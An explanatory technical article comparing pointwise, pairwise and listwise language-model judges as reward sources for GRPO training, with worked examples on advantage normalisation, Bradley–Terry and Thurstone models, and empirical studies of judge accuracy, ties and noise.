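# Pairwise and pointwise language-model judges as sources of reward in reinforcement learning

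## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning improves a language model, called the policy, by repeating three steps. The policy samples answers, called rollouts; an outside process gives each rollout a number, called the reward; and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded rollouts more likely. For an agent that searches the web or calls other tools, a rollout is the whole trajectory of steps. In some tasks a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer to a maths problem against the known solution or by running code against tests. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable, and calls tasks with subjective criteria, such as creativity or aesthetics, non-verifiable.

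Much of what people want from language models is non-verifiable. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to plan trips, a task with no answer key because a good plan balances budget against timing and personal taste. People could rate the plans, but not fast enough for training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, which required more than five million verdicts. That run used maths, code and logic problems, so the developers could score the outputs with rules. Where no rule exists, developers usually use a second language model, called the judge.

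### One prompt, three formats

Suppose the prompt is "Write a short apology to a customer whose parcel came a week late", and the policy produces four rollouts. Rollout A apologises for the delay and refunds the postage. B does the same and explains what went wrong. C admits the delay but blames the courier. D is polite and generic. A developer can present these rollouts to a judge in three ways.

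| Format | What the judge sees | Instruction | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The prompt and B | Rate this answer from 1 to 10 | 9 |
| Pairwise | The prompt, A and B | Say which answer is better | B |
| Listwise | The prompt, A, B, C and D | Rank the answers from best to worst | B, A, D, C |

Real instructions are longer. For example, the pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the qualities to look for (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity) and requires step-by-step reasoning before the score. A judge call is one request to the judge. Judging all four apologies takes four pointwise calls, one listwise call, or six pairwise calls, one for each possible pair.

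The formats differ in whether the judge sees other answers. The form of the output matters less, since a judge can compare answers and still return numbers. The pairwise judge in *ArenaRL* scores each of the two trajectories separately; it reads the pair in both orders, and the method adds up the results. The listwise judge in *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), built for machine translation, writes a comparative analysis, then a ranking, then scores that must agree with the ranking. Yang and colleagues point out that such scores are local. A 9 for the best of four weak translations need not mean the same as a 9 in another group.

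### Rubrics

Any of these judges can work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no items.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned lists of the atomic kind into a reward for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and gave each criterion a weight. The judge then decided whether a rollout met criterion $j$, with $c_j = 1$ for yes and $c_j = 0$ for no, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the rollout earned:

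$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Their weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the late parcel might make it essential to acknowledge the delay, important to offer a remedy and optional to explain the cause, and it might list blaming someone else as a pitfall. Apology A misses only the explanation, so it earns 2.6 of 2.9 points, or 0.90. C acknowledges the delay but offers no remedy or explanation and blames someone else, so it earns 1.0 of 2.9, or 0.34.

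Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed sum. In one comparison, they trained policies on 3,500 health prompts and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A policy rewarded with bare 1–10 scores reached 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised that to 31.7%, and using a rubric derived from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Some of the rubric's lead may come from the test, which also grades by rubric. But that can't explain all of it, because in a separate experiment rubric training also beat bare scores, by a smaller margin, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam.

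The choice of rubric is independent of the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give their pairwise judge a rubric that covers the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answer. So an experiment that compares a pairwise judge with a rubric to a pointwise judge without one changes two things at once, and it provides little evidence about the effect of pairwise comparison alone.

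### From scores to updates

A verdict does nothing until an algorithm converts it into a change in the policy. The algorithm at the centre of this debate is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the policy's other answers to the same prompt as the yardstick. One step goes like this:

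1. The trainer takes a prompt and samples a group of G rollouts from the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and *DeepSeek-R1* used G = 16.
2. A judge, or a checking program, gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the rollout's advantage, $A_i$.
5. The optimiser raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to its size. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

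Write $\mu$ for the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. Steps 3 and 4 then amount to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In the last step, a clipping rule limits how much the objective can gain from moving a probability far in one update, and a penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself. Neither depends on how the judge reached its verdict.

If a pointwise judge gives the four apologies 7, 9, 4 and 6, the mean is 6.5. The squared deviations average 3.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.80. The right half of the table repeats the calculation for a more generous judge that adds one point to every score.

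| Rollout | Score | Minus mean (6.5) | Advantage | Score + 1 | Minus mean (7.5) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| B | 9 | 2.5 | 1.39 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.39 |
| C | 4 | −2.5 | −1.39 | 5 | −2.5 | −1.39 |
| D | 6 | −0.5 | −0.28 | 7 | −0.5 | −0.28 |

The extra point raises every score and the mean equally, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted, as any other constant would. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also changes nothing, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor.

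Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, make the reason visible by rewriting the advantage so that individual rewards appear only in differences:

$$A_i = \frac{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}(r_j - r_k)^2}}$$

For B, the differences are 2 (from A), 0 (from itself), 5 (from C) and 3 (from D). They sum to 10, and a quarter of that is the 2.5 in the table. GRPO therefore compares answers even when the judge scores each one separately. With G = 2, the advantages show only which answer scored higher. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether the scores were 7 and 6 or 10 and 1.

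### What GRPO needs from a judge

This cancellation is central to the dispute over judging formats because it lets GRPO do without most calibration. Calibration here means that the same score stands for the same quality across answers, prompts and stages of training. If a judge marked every poem two points too low and every business email two points too high, the advantages would be the same, since GRPO never compares a poem with an email. The judge does have to place answers correctly relative to others in the same group, and Yang and colleagues conclude that accurate ranking within the group is the property that matters.

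In a group of more than two answers, the spacing between scores matters as well as their order. With scores of 9, 8, 7 and 1, the mean is 6.25, so the third answer gets a small positive advantage of 0.24. If rank points of 4, 3, 2 and 1 replace those scores, the order stays the same, but the third answer falls below the mean. Its advantage becomes −0.45, and training pushes it down instead of up. A judge that orders a group well can be useful even if its scores can't be compared across prompts, but someone still has to decide how far apart the ranks should be when turning them into rewards.

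Because step 4 rescales every group to the same spread, a group of near-identical answers produces advantages as large as a group with one very good answer and one very bad one, and in the near-identical group the gaps may be mostly the judge's noise. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which makes ties a practical problem for pointwise judges. Some variants of the algorithm leave out the division, including Dr. GRPO, which keeps only the subtraction, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. A constant added to every reward in a group still cancels under Dr. GRPO, but a multiplier no longer does. Calibration therefore matters a little more than under GRPO, because a judge that spreads its scores more widely on some prompts gives those prompts more influence over the policy.

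If a rollout's reward depends on how it compares with the rest of its group, changing one rollout changes the rewards of the others, which does not happen with pointwise scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this alters what GRPO optimises.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Moving between comparisons and scores requires some assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate chess players and sports teams. It gives each answer a hidden quality $q$ and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference:

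$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal quality, the formula gives each a one-half probability of winning. If A's quality exceeds B's by 1, A wins about 73% of the time. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap in quality from the results. If a judge prefers A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 1. Developers have long trained reward models this way, by fitting a network's scores to a large set of human or machine preferences. The trained network scores one answer at a time, so it is a pointwise judge even though it was trained on pairs.

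Here too, adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this holds even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better, on the whole, than the answers to another. GRPO does not need that information. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, notes that the algorithm suits reward models because they typically learn from comparisons on the same question.

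In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of winning, but GRPO loses this meaning when it divides by the standard deviation. The model also assumes that a single score per answer determines the win probability in every comparison. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2 and beat it about 88% of the time. Real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences.

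### Two claims for comparing

GRPO turns pointwise scores into comparisons when it subtracts the mean, so the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging matters only if it changes which answer ranks higher, or by how much. Advocates of pairwise judging argue that it does. Zhang and colleagues appeal to decision theory to argue that preferences between two items are more stable than absolute ratings, and they also argue that pointwise scores bunch together as the policy improves. Their first claim means that a judge that sees two answers side by side should order them correctly more often than one that scores each alone.

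The second claim is that the gain justifies the extra compute, which can be false even if the first claim is true. With G = 16 rollouts per prompt, a pointwise judge needs 16 calls. Comparing every pair takes 120 calls, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the first answer. Schedules that skip most of the pairs need fewer calls. But a fair comparison with the 240-call method would give the pointwise judge 240 calls too, so it could score every rollout 15 times and average the results.

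## Whether judges order answers better by comparing than by scoring

When researchers call one judging format more reliable than another, they may mean any of three properties, and a judge can have one without the others. Ordering accuracy is how often the judge puts two answers in the right order. Calibration is whether a score means the same quality wherever it appears. Repeatability is how closely the judge's results match when it judges the same answers again.

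Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate 232 machine-learning conference submissions from 1 to 10 after reading only their titles and abstracts. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the human reviewers' average scores (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), so it could order the papers to some extent. But its ratings were poorly calibrated, with 97% of them between 6 and 8, while the reviewers' averages ran from 1 to 10 with a mean of 5.2. It gave a 7 to one paper that all three reviewers had given a 1.

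Huang and Zhou then ran the judge three times over a larger pool of 11,513 submissions. A typical paper's rating varied by only about 0.23 points between runs, but the ratings of different papers were so close together that these small changes reordered them, and the rankings from two runs correlated at only 0.36. Consistent rankings can also be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce the same order every time, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter answer was better.

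Averaging several runs makes a judge's results more repeatable, and it improves the ordering if random variation was causing some of the mistakes. It can't fix calibration, because the average of five inflated ratings is still inflated. Inflation does no harm in GRPO, so any advantage of comparing has to come mainly from ordering answers more accurately.

### Why a shared standard might help

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus noise. Part of the noise comes from how the judge reads the answer. The rest comes from the standard it applies, including how strict it is and how much weight it gives to accuracy or style. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it sets its standard anew each time.

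If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the excess cancels in GRPO. If the excess varies from call to call, it raises some rollouts' scores relative to others. When the judge evaluates two answers in the same call, however, it applies the same standard to both, so any quirk in that standard affects them equally.

Some numbers show how much this could matter. Let answer A be better than answer B by 0.5, and let the noise in each score follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If the judge scores the answers in separate calls, the noise in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$. The chance that A gets the higher score is

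$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{1.41}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the judge compares the answers directly, and that the noise in this one comparison is 0.5. The chance of the right order becomes $\Phi(0.5/0.5) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84$.

The whole gain of 20 points follows from assuming that a comparison has noise of 0.5. A formula from psychology shows what that assumption involves. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927), each thing a person judges produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever impression is stronger at the time. The law relates the scale values $S_1$ and $S_2$ of two items to how often people prefer the first:

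$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the amounts by which the two impressions vary, and $x_{12}$ converts the share of judgments that favour item 1 into standard deviations (84% converts to 1). The term that matters for language-model judges is $r$, the correlation between the two errors within a single judgment. A shared standard pushes both impressions up or down together, which raises $r$ and shrinks the square root. With both $\sigma$ values set to 1 and a quality gap of 0.5, the formula gives these results:

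| Correlation between the two errors | Noise in the comparison | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | 84% |

Comparing reaches 84% only if seven-eighths of the variance in each score comes from the shifting standard and one-eighth from the reading of the answer. If the split is even, comparing gains five points instead of 20. Comparing can also introduce errors, because the judge has to consider two long answers at once and may favour the one it reads first. These errors add to the noise, and if the total noise rises above 1.41, scoring the answers separately works better.

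### The condition for people

There is a simple argument that comparing can never win. Anyone who has scores can sort them, so a set of scores seems to contain every comparison and more besides. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes, with a tie as half a mistake. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

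| Task | Wrong order when comparing | Wrong order when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

The other two tasks, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. People disagreed less when comparing than when scoring, though for the taglines the rate fell only from 31% to 29%. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare two things through a separate process, with its own and usually smaller errors, rather than by silently scoring each one and subtracting. The sorting argument therefore fails.

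Fewer mistakes per judgment do not settle the matter, because a comparison gives only one bit of information and a score gives more. The same study therefore asks which method recovers the true qualities better from an equal number of judgments. Let there be $d$ items and $n$ judgments, spread evenly, with noise $\sigma_c$ in each score and $\sigma_o$ in each comparison. For the best possible estimator in the worst case, the average squared error per item is

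$$\text{scoring: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number no greater than 1/4 that gets smaller as the possible quality gaps grow relative to the noise. The factor $d/n$ appears everywhere, so it drops out of the choice between the methods. Comparing is better when its noise per judgment is low enough relative to the noise in scoring, however many items there are and however many judgments the researcher can afford.

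The theorem doesn't help much in deciding how low the noise in comparisons must be. Because $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, the upper bound guarantees an advantage for comparing only when the noise in a comparison is below about a ninth of the noise in a score, and comparing may well be better at much higher levels. Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2015 follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, extends the result to a broader family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, and also covers judges who pick the best of several items. Showing more items at once changes the constants in the bounds but not how quickly the error falls as judgments accumulate.

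In one case in the 2014 study, scoring estimated the true values slightly better than comparing did. The researchers repeatedly pooled the answers of five people and estimated the values from them. For city distances, the squared error was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, where the two methods had produced similar numbers of errors, it was 0.350 with scores and 0.358 with comparisons. The comparisons still recovered the order better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13. The better method can therefore depend on whether the user wants the values or, as in GRPO, mostly the order.

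### Tests on language-model judges

People may compare well for reasons that don't apply to a language model. Three studies test directly whether comparing helps a model by having it judge the same answers both one at a time and together.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) studied language models as judges of how native-like an answer sounds. Their dataset contains 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. People graded each answer from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with the local culture or accuracy about local facts. Eight judge models graded 1,766 pairs set aside for testing. In the pointwise condition, a judge saw one answer and a five-point rubric. In the pairwise condition, it saw both answers and graded each. The researchers inferred which answer a judge preferred from its two grades and never asked it directly.

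Seeing both answers helped all eight judges. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge's win, loss or tie matched the human result, rose by up to 18.0 percentage points. Macro-F1, which measures how well a judge assigns each of the five grades, rose by up to 12.4 points. The second result is a little surprising, because it means that reading another answer improved the grades themselves as well as their order.

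Whitehouse and colleagues also gave the pointwise judges three graded examples, one poor, one middling and one good. The examples raised Macro-F1 for every judge, by 1 to 8 points, but changed preference accuracy by at most 3 points in either direction. The judges therefore learned the scale from the examples, but not how to tell two particular answers apart, which helps explain the gain from comparing. That gain does not depend on a rubric, because every judge did better on both measures with two answers and no rubric than with one answer and a detailed rubric.

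*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that two Gemini models ordered partial trajectories more accurately by comparing or ranking them than by scoring them, and that comparing and ranking were about equally accurate. The trajectories came from LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a policy learns to land a spacecraft on a pad. The task has a known reward, so the correct order did not depend on human opinion. Yu turned 2,046 partial trajectories into short texts that described the craft's movement, its engine use and the outcome. The models scored each text from 0 to 10, chose between two texts, and ranked all those from the same moment in the simulation. Yu then compared the resulting order with the reward that each trajectory went on to collect, using 6,792 pairs for scoring and ranking and 823 for direct comparison.

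The third set of tests comes from Yang and colleagues, who built the listwise translation judge. Before training their own judge, they measured how well Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 ordered translations when they scored each one alone and when they saw the candidates together. Five of the six test sets used human ratings of up to four translations of each source text. The sixth was a challenge set of idioms, slang and specialist terms, in which the judge was correct if it preferred an expert's translation to a machine's.

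| Test | Judge | Alone | Together | Credit for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-like answers | Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% | Only if people also tied |
| Native-like answers | GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% | Only if people also tied |
| Simulated landings | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | Half |
| Simulated landings | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | Half |
| Translations | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 51.7% | 67.7% | Only if the true ratings tied |
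| Translations | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.2% | 70.1% | Only if the true ratings tied |

The figures for landings are for ranking, and those for translations are averages over the six test sets. The percentages aren't comparable between tasks because the tests treat ties differently, but comparing did better than scoring in every row, and it did so without using more calls. A single call covered both answers in a pair or all the candidate translations, and ranking the landings took two calls per group, while scoring them took about seven.

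### Broken ties and corrected mistakes

In GRPO, a judge that scores the worse of two answers higher pushes the policy towards that answer, while a judge that gives both the same score only fails to signal which is better. The language and translation tests count ties and reversals as equally wrong, which makes scoring look worse than it would be as a training signal.

Yu's test gives half credit for ties, which is closer to what GRPO needs and allows a rough calculation. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger judge, gave tied scores to 50% of pairs. Those ties contribute 25 of its 55.3 points in the table. The other 30.3 points come from the remaining half of the pairs, so Flash's scores were right on about 61% of untied pairs. Its rankings, which almost never tied, were right about 66% of the time. For Flash-Lite, the same calculation gives about 63% for untied scores and 64% for rankings. Most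 of the advantage of ranking therefore came from breaking ties. The calculation probably understates the benefit of comparing somewhat, because the pairs with untied scores are likely to be the easier ones.

Ties also explain why Flash scored the landings less accurately than Flash-Lite in the same test, even though it ranked them more accurately. Flash gave 0 to 274 of the descriptions and 9 to another 731, together about half of the total. So a developer who replaces a pointwise judge with a more capable model may get a worse reward.

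Much of the remaining error came from a landing rule missing from the judges' instructions, not from the format. The judges were told to prefer a craft that came to rest on the pad. In many runs that hit the time limit, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. When one craft had crashed and the other had not, both judges ranked the pair correctly nearly every time.

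The human annotators in Whitehouse and colleagues' study saw both answers together when they graded them, as the pairwise judges did. If people grade an answer differently when they see it beside another, this gave the pairwise judges an advantage that is little evidence of which format is more accurate. The simulator's reward doesn't have this problem, and the pairwise judges also did better there, by about 7 to 10 points.

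### Where comparing helps most

In the landing test, comparing helped more when the trajectories clearly differed than when they were close. Yu found that comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the difference in reward was clear, but every format was close to chance when the rewards were nearly equal. In a related test on pairs of crashes that were almost equally bad, Flash-Lite picked the better one only 53% of the time. Yang and colleagues, however, argue that a judge that reads translations one at a time misses small differences in style and meaning, which suggests that comparing would help most when answers differ only slightly.

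The translation results fit this pattern, though not obviously. The largest gains came from the challenge set, where Gemini-2.5-Pro went from 51% to 89% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 47% to 82%. On the other five sets, their average gains were about 9 and 12 points. An expert's rendering of an idiom differs greatly from a machine's literal one, but the literal version may be fluent, so the mistake is hard for a judge to detect until the correct reading appears next to it.

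This is a second way comparing can help. The rival answer gives the judge information about what a good answer contains, whereas in the noise model it only supplies a common standard. The benefit depends on having at least one good answer to compare with, which the challenge set guaranteed by including an expert's translation. A GRPO group contains only the policy's own rollouts, so if they all misread the idiom in the same way, comparing them won't help the judge notice the mistake.

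Training can also close much of the gap between scoring and comparing. Yang and colleagues trained a pointwise Bradley–Terry reward model on preferences between pairs of translations. It averaged 62.8% on the five ordinary test sets, while their listwise judge, trained from the same base model, averaged 62.5%. On the challenge set, the listwise judge led 74% to 59%. Seeing the other candidates helped mainly when one of them revealed a mistake in another.

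### A study in which comparing did not improve the order

The paper-review study was less favourable to pairwise comparison. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate papers one at a time and also compare them in pairs, with about ten comparisons per paper. They converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The Elo order had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.42 for the single ratings, a difference too small to favour either method.

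The accept-or-reject decisions differed greatly. With the acceptance line at 6, the single ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had placed below it, because nearly every paper got at least a 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%. From these decisions alone, comparing would seem to have made the judge far more discerning.

To test whether the cutoff for rejection explained Elo's earlier advantage, the researchers adjusted it separately for each method on a pool of 8,655 papers, so that each method rejected 59.5% of them, the same share as the reviewers. This did not change the order of the papers. Agreement with the reviewers' decisions, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for single ratings but only from 0.076 to 0.079 for Elo, giving single ratings a small but statistically significant lead. Elo's earlier advantage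 had come from where its scores fell relative to the original cutoff, and partly from the researchers' decision to stretch the Elo ratings over the full range from 1 to 10.

If the same holds for rewards, there is much less reason to use comparisons in GRPO, which ignores both the level and the overall spread of the scores. A method that only places scores more accurately on the scale doesn't improve GRPO's training signal. Evidence that comparisons produce better pass-or-fail decisions, or an average score closer to the human average, is therefore weak evidence that they produce better rewards.

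The result may not fully carry over to GRPO, where all the answers in a group respond to one prompt. These papers covered unrelated subjects, and in one comparison the judge had to choose between a theory of adversarial training and a method for detecting copyright infringement in artwork. Two answers to the same question have far more points that can be compared directly, and the three tests that favoured comparing all used answers to the same prompt or runs from the same moment. The Elo ratings were also a fairly weak way to use the comparisons. Each paper was compared with only about ten of 231 possible opponents, and Huang and Zhou note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results would have been a stronger method. On a subset of 126 papers with citation records, Elo agreed with the reviewers better than the single ratings did (0.35 against 0.29), so which method did better varied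 even within the study.

A rank correlation over a wide pool can also hide ties that would matter within a group. The single ratings used only five different values, and 87 of the 232 papers shared the highest one. Such ratings can still separate broad bands of quality, which is enough for a respectable correlation when the papers range from very bad to excellent. Sixteen rollouts from one policy are likely to be much more alike. If most of them get the same rating, the scores give GRPO little to train on, and changing the acceptance threshold can't separate them.

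### Spending the same number of calls

Huang and Zhou also compared the two methods using the same number of calls. Ten comparisons per paper require five calls per paper, since each call covers two papers, so they had the pointwise judge rate every paper five times and averaged the results. This raised the correlation with the reviewers from 0.40 for a single rating to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Elo. Averaging only two ratings gave 0.46.

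In the earlier example, where each score has noise of 1, averaging $k$ independent scores per answer would in principle reduce the noise in the difference to $\sqrt{2/k}$. With $k = 8$ the noise is 0.5, and the averaged scores order the pair correctly 84% of the time, as the single comparison did. This takes 16 calls for one pair instead of one, but the scores can be reused for every other pair in the group. With $G = 16$, scoring every rollout eight times takes 128 calls, and comparing every pair once takes 120. The comparisons should still produce a somewhat better ranking, because each rollout takes part in 15 of them and their errors also partly average out.

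This calculation assumes that every error is random, so each new call gives the judge another chance to get the answer right. The small gains after the second rating suggest that many of GPT-4o-mini's errors were not random. A judge that misses a mistranslated idiom when it scores the translation alone may miss it again on the eighth call. Averaging can't correct that kind of error, but showing the judge a better translation in the same call sometimes can.

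## Ties and narrow score ranges in pointwise judging

A pointwise judge that gives most answers an 8 or a 9 produces both ties and near-ties. When all the scores in a group are tied, the policy learns nothing from them. If the judge's score is only one part of the reward, the other part then determines the ranking, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves for a reward that also depends on successful execution. Near-ties can do more harm, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can make the advantages from slight score differences as large as those from wide score gaps.

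### Discriminative collapse

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the trip-planning agents, expect near-ties to become more common as training succeeds. The policy's rollouts become more alike, and a pointwise judge scores them all within a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's random variation does not shrink with the band, so the differences between scores come mostly from noise, and the division passes that noise on to the policy. They call this discriminative collapse.

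Suppose a group has eight rollouts with true qualities between 0.84 and 0.86, and the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each. The table shows one set of scores such a judge might give.

| Rollout | True quality | Advantage from true quality | Judge's score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.860 | 1.55 | 0.849 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.857 | 1.09 | 0.881 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.854 | 0.62 | 0.847 | −0.20 |
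| D | 0.851 | 0.16 | 0.824 | −1.42 |
| E | 0.849 | −0.16 | 0.866 | 0.81 |
| F | 0.846 | −0.62 | 0.864 | 0.70 |
| G | 0.843 | −1.09 | 0.823 | −1.48 |
| H | 0.840 | −1.55 | 0.852 | 0.07 |

Training slightly discourages A, the best rollout, and slightly encourages H, the worst. It strongly encourages E and F, though both are below average in true quality. The scores put 11 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, about the average for noise of this size. The true qualities have a standard deviation of only 0.0064, so they account for about 9% of the expected variance in the scores, and noise accounts for the rest. If the qualities had ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 with similar spacing, the same noise would have accounted for less than 2% of the variance. In the narrow group, averaging about ten scores per rollout would reduce the noise to the size of the real differences.

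*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described the same problem earlier in image generation and called it "illusory advantage". The paper shows that the gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, which grows as the scores cluster. However, the deviations from the mean shrink along with $\sigma$, so a narrow group gets an update the same size as a wide group's.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Random errors favour different sorts of rollout on different prompts, so over many prompts they should largely cancel and mainly slow training. Zhang and colleagues also count a preference for long answers as noise, but it consistently favours longer rollouts. It may decide the order among near-equal answers, and training will then make the policy's answers steadily longer.

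### Measuring the noise

Zhang and colleagues checked for collapse on one example query from training. They compared the spread of scores across the group in a single round with the variation in each trajectory's score over repeated rounds, and found the two comparable. This is worse than it may sound, because the spread in a single round already includes the noise. If the errors are independent of quality, then on average

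$$\sigma_{\text{group}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

If the noise is 90% as large as the group's spread, real differences account for only 19% of the variance. But one query can't show how common this is across prompts, or that the noise comes to dominate as the policy improves. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise describes trouble in GRPO when the noise in repeated scores of the same response is large relative to the true gaps within the group. A developer could test for this by rescoring a sample of groups at several stages of training.

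Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, ran a larger repeat test. They trained a model to answer questions about images, using a program to check the final answers and a judge to assess the reasoning. In one version, the judge scored each rollout separately from 0 to 1. In the other, it ranked all the rollouts with correct answers in a single call. The researchers sampled 500 prompts with 8 rollouts each, assigned rewards four times with each method, and measured how much each rollout's reward varied between repeats. The mean variance was 0.026 for scoring and 0.016 for joint ranking, a reduction of about 38%.

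These two variances are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. Halving every score would cut its variance to a quarter without changing GRPO's advantages. The ranking rewards run from −0.5 to 0.5 and average zero among the correct rollouts, which removes any shift common to those rollouts. GRPO would also remove a shift from the scores if it were common to the whole group. A rollout always gets a ranking reward of zero if its answer is wrong or if it is the only correct one in its group, so its reward has no variance. A judge that declared every group a complete tie would also produce rewards with zero variance, but the policy would learn nothing from them.

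Noise matters relative to the spread within the group, which can't be determined from the two means. For eight correct rollouts ranked without ties, the ranking rewards have a variance of 0.107 across the group, so noise of 0.016 would be fairly small. For the scores, a variance of 0.026 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16, which is too large for scores that stay between 0.8 and 0.9. The test is therefore better evidence of unstable scoring than of a narrow range.

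Jia and colleagues add the judge's reward to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, so their raw variances can be compared when a group has both right and wrong answers. The gap of 1 puts both methods on a common scale, and a lower variance means less noise. When all the answers are right, the 1 cancels and only the ratio of noise to spread matters. The same is always true of non-verifiable tasks, which have no reward for correctness. A fairer test for those tasks would convert both kinds of reward into advantages before measuring how much they vary.

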